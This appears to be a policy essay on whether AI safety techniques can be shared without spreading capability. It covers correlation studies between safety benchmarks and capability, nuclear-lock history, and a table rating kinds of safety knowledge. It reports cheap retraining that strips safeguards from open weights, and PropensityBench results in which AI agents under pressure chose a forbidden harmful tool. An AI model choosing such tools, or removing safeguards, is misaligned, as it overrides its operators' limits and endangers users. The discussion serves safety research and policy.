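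Blomquist and colleagues call the problem the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety measures make models more capable, and others work only with the help of a model that is already very capable. In their example, interpretability helps a developer supervise a model by showing how it reasons, but the developer could also use that understanding to build riskier applications.

They think some safety work is clearly separate from capability, including tools that detect harmful content, tests of safety properties, incident response plans, documentation standards, auditing tools, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. They consider other work closely tied to capability: alignment research that requires a deep understanding of advanced AI, tests that rely on sophisticated AI reasoning, reliability improvements, and methods for supervising models that are hard for people to check.

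The lists are a useful start, but the boundary between them is blurry. Testing is on both, and tools for explaining a model's behaviour are on the separable list even though interpretability is the example given of the paradox. How separable a method is depends largely on how strong a model it requires. Two nurses with a list of questions can check a clinic's AI assistant. To check a model that writes better code than any engineer, a developer may need another model that can follow the code, which would also be a strong programmer.

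Learning from human feedback was developed partly for safety, but it can also improve a product. The 2017 method from OpenAI and DeepMind was partly a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. For a chatbot, people compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly on the second model. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach.

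*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this method as an example of a "capability externality", a gain in performance that comes with a gain in safety. Keeping the method secret might have slowed the commercial race that followed ChatGPT, but it would also have left other developers with models that were harder to steer. A patent would not have kept the method from them.

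A safety method can also be dangerous without making a model more capable. Many alignment methods make a model do what its operator wants, which can cause harm if the operator is malicious. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some of these methods may therefore raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns about censorship. A government could take the technique that stops a clinic's AI assistant from recommending a fatal dose and use it to block answers about contraception.

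Neither paper recommends giving up alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests that every technical paper on alignment should include a short assessment of how malicious people might use the technique. That would take researchers an afternoon and seems a better first step than keeping the paper secret.

### Measuring the overlap

Until 2024, people mostly argued about the overlap from intuition. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was a weighted combination of its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for about 71 per cent of it.

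They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no consistent relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed. For comparison, they noted that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. They treated anything below 0.4 as low.

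| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| **Knowing everyday ethical norms** | 0.82 |
| **Avoiding common misconceptions** | 0.81 |
| **Giving answers that people prefer in conversation** | 0.79 |
| **Treating groups equally in decisions** | 0.33 |
| **Resisting jailbreaks written by people** | −0.31 |
| **Not just telling users what they want to hear** | −0.67 |
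| **Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons** | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its results on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They say that scores for preferred answers correlate highly with capability because people like intelligent assistants, so training a model to please people rewards competence as well as good behaviour.

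The models in this study are now old, and later work suggests that capability contributes even less to safe behaviour than the top half of the table implies. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a task that they could complete with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors, the instructions warned against the harmful one, and the researchers added pressures such as a deadline or a shortage of money. They found that a model's general capability was "largely decoupled" from its tendency to choose the harmful tool. When they gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its description and warnings the same, OpenAI's o4-mini chose it 59.3 per cent of the time, up from 15.8 per cent.

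In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' knowledge with three kinds of behaviour. More knowledgeable models were better at completing customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 across 40. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08 in the smaller group and 0.34 in the larger one. Neither change between groups was large enough to rule out chance.

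Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among seven models, those that did better on one safety test seemed to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is larger but still modest.

More recent models also show no consistent link between capability and safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had a capability score 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's but an average safety score 0.09 points lower. In biology, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found signs that models' hazardous knowledge and their willingness to refuse dangerous requests were independent.

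These results strengthen the case for sharing safety methods, because a country that obtains a more capable model can't assume it is safer. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on who made them. The developers' methods may explain the difference, although the study can't show that they do.

The results are weaker evidence that sharing a method is harmless, because all these studies compare finished models. To find out whether a technique spreads capability, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, one with the technique and one without, and test both for safety and for dangerous skills. If the technique halved the rate of harmful answers and left scores on a hacking test unchanged, the developer would find it hard to justify secrecy on security grounds. If the hacking score rose by a third, the developer would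 have a good argument for secrecy, and it could publish the two figures without revealing how the technique works.

### Techniques and weights

Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers stripped the safeguards from published model weights by retraining them for a few hundred dollars or less. According to Gomes, Britain's AI Security Institute has found that current protections against such tampering are inadequate.

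Gomes points out that services that let customers retrain a hosted model have the same weakness. However, the company running the service can spot the retraining and close the account. With open weights, nobody tests the altered copy before people use it, and Toh and Jain stress that the developer's safety results don't apply to it.

People can also damage safeguards by accident. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study, compared 32 open models and found that later training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. The three safest were two OpenAI models and one from Alibaba, so a model with open weights can be among the safest, at least until someone changes it. A contractor who retrains one of them on a hospital's records might, without noticing, make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

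A published method for testing and restoring the safeguards would help that contractor but do little for a criminal, who wants the safeguards gone. The risks of open weights are therefore a poor reason to keep refusal training secret.

A developer may have good reason to delay publishing the details of a new attack or to keep a classifier's exact settings private, but that doesn't justify withholding the whole method indefinitely.

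### What rivals could work on together

The overlap matters most between countries that see each other as military threats. Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers mostly based in Britain and the United States, examined which areas of technical safety such countries could work on together. Three of them also worked on Blomquist and colleagues' paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

They considered four risks. Joint research might make AI in general more capable, or help one country catch up with another. It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. A partner might also use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

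Bucknall and colleagues judged that research on verification would be relatively safe to share. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking a claim doesn't usually make the system better, and the parties can agree in advance on what they will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But building verification into chips could require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and one side might hide a flaw that lets it cheat. The researchers suggest developing the system in public and paying people who find flaws.

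Shared protocols also looked suitable, because countries would mostly be writing down what they already knew. They could agree on what counts as an AI incident, what to include in a report and who should receive it. American and Chinese hospitals could then describe the same failure in comparable terms without either country revealing how it trains models. The main danger is that governments or companies will shape the standards to suit themselves.

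Infrastructure is harder to share safely. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to train dangerous models, and a partner could tamper with it. Simple testing software, such as Singapore's Moonshot toolkit, carries much less risk.

Joint testing has large benefits but can also spread dangerous capability. Partners who speak different languages could produce much better multilingual tests, which teams like the one in Nairobi need. But testing a model's most dangerous skills means finding ways to bring out its full ability, and those methods can also improve the model. For example, "think step by step" began as a simple prompt, and developers now build the instruction into some products. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could also show someone trying to build such a model how close they are.

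A trusted intermediary might solve part of this problem. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using one to share safety advances while protecting sensitive details. For example, a government institute could keep a set of dangerous biology questions secret, run them on a foreign developer's model in a secure facility, and report only whether the model passed. Both sides would have to trust the institute, and a developer whose model failed would learn little about how to fix it.

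Bucknall and colleagues compared risks and left the benefits for others to study, and their rankings are judgements rather than measurements. Still, researchers in rival countries already work together. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have collaborated with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

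### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar choice during the Cold War. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent detonation without the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war that destroyed both countries. This was a weakest-link problem, and the United States shared the basic designs.

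The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this and later cases in his 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*. Drawing on Ding's work, Bucknall and colleagues write that both governments saw the benefit and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The United States also shared designs rather than finished locks, so Soviet engineers didn't have to trust American hardware inside their bombs.

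Later locks were much more sophisticated, and engineers built them deeper into the weapon, so explaining how one worked could mean explaining part of the warhead. When Chinese scientists sought help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States declined. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Ding's conclusion that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high level of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets.

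After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories built that trust over years of visits. American scientists helped Russian scientists guard and keep track of plutonium and enriched uranium. Neither side had to explain its warheads. Russia ended most of this work in 2014, when relations worsened over Ukraine.

Cooperation with China has been more fragile. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that it followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn. The countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these broke down at the end of the decade after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In 2016 the two governments opened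 a nuclear security centre near Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit focused on nuclear threats, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

This history suggests that AI developers should share simple, self-contained safeguards early. A format for incident reports or a method for logging what an AI agent does resembles an early lock, since a developer can explain it without describing the model. A technique that depends on the internal workings of one company's best model is more like a later lock. Developers would need a working relationship before sharing such a technique, and they can't build one in the middle of a crisis.

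The analogy has limits. The American government controlled the locks and could decide to share them, while private companies own most AI safeguards and may refuse to share them for commercial reasons. Rivals also had an obvious use for locks on weapons they already had, whereas a developer may not believe that its model is dangerous. An agreement between two powers does not help the health ministry or the team in Nairobi unless those powers publish the results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes a common criticism of the nuclear regime, that relying on a club of advanced states can deepen global inequality.

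### Sorting safety knowledge

In the table, benefit means how much sharing would help developers, testers and public services elsewhere, and risk means how much it would help an attacker or a military rival. Nobody has measured either, so the ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Kind of knowledge | Benefit | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports** | High | Low | Anyone running a similar system can check for the same failure. Details of an unrepaired flaw should wait for the repair. |
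| **Reporting formats and safety procedures** | High | Low | They mostly record what developers already know and don't improve a model. |
| **Tests of ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice** | High | Low | They show buyers which model is safer. Developers may train on published questions, so testers need to keep some back. |
| **Monitoring classifiers** | High | Low to medium | They protect users without making the model more capable, but attackers can practise on a copy. |
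| **Methods for training models to refuse dangerous requests** | High | Low to medium | They help careful developers. Governments could use them for censorship. |
| **Methods for verifying claims about AI systems** | High between rivals | Low to medium | They can make agreements enforceable, but may expose details of chips or data centres. |
| **General methods for learning from human preferences** | High | High when new, low now | They made models more useful as well as easier to steer. The basic method has been public since 2017. |
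| **Interpretability methods** | Medium to high | Medium | They may reveal deception, and may also help developers build stronger models. |
| **Oversight methods that need very strong models** | Low for most countries now | Medium to high | Few teams could run them, and a model that can check difficult work can often do it too. |
| **Tests for weapons and hacking skills** | High for governments and leading developers | High | They can expose sensitive information and ways to bring out a model's full abilities. A trusted institute could share the results alone. |
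| **Weights of the most capable models** | High | High | They allow local use and independent research, but users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. |
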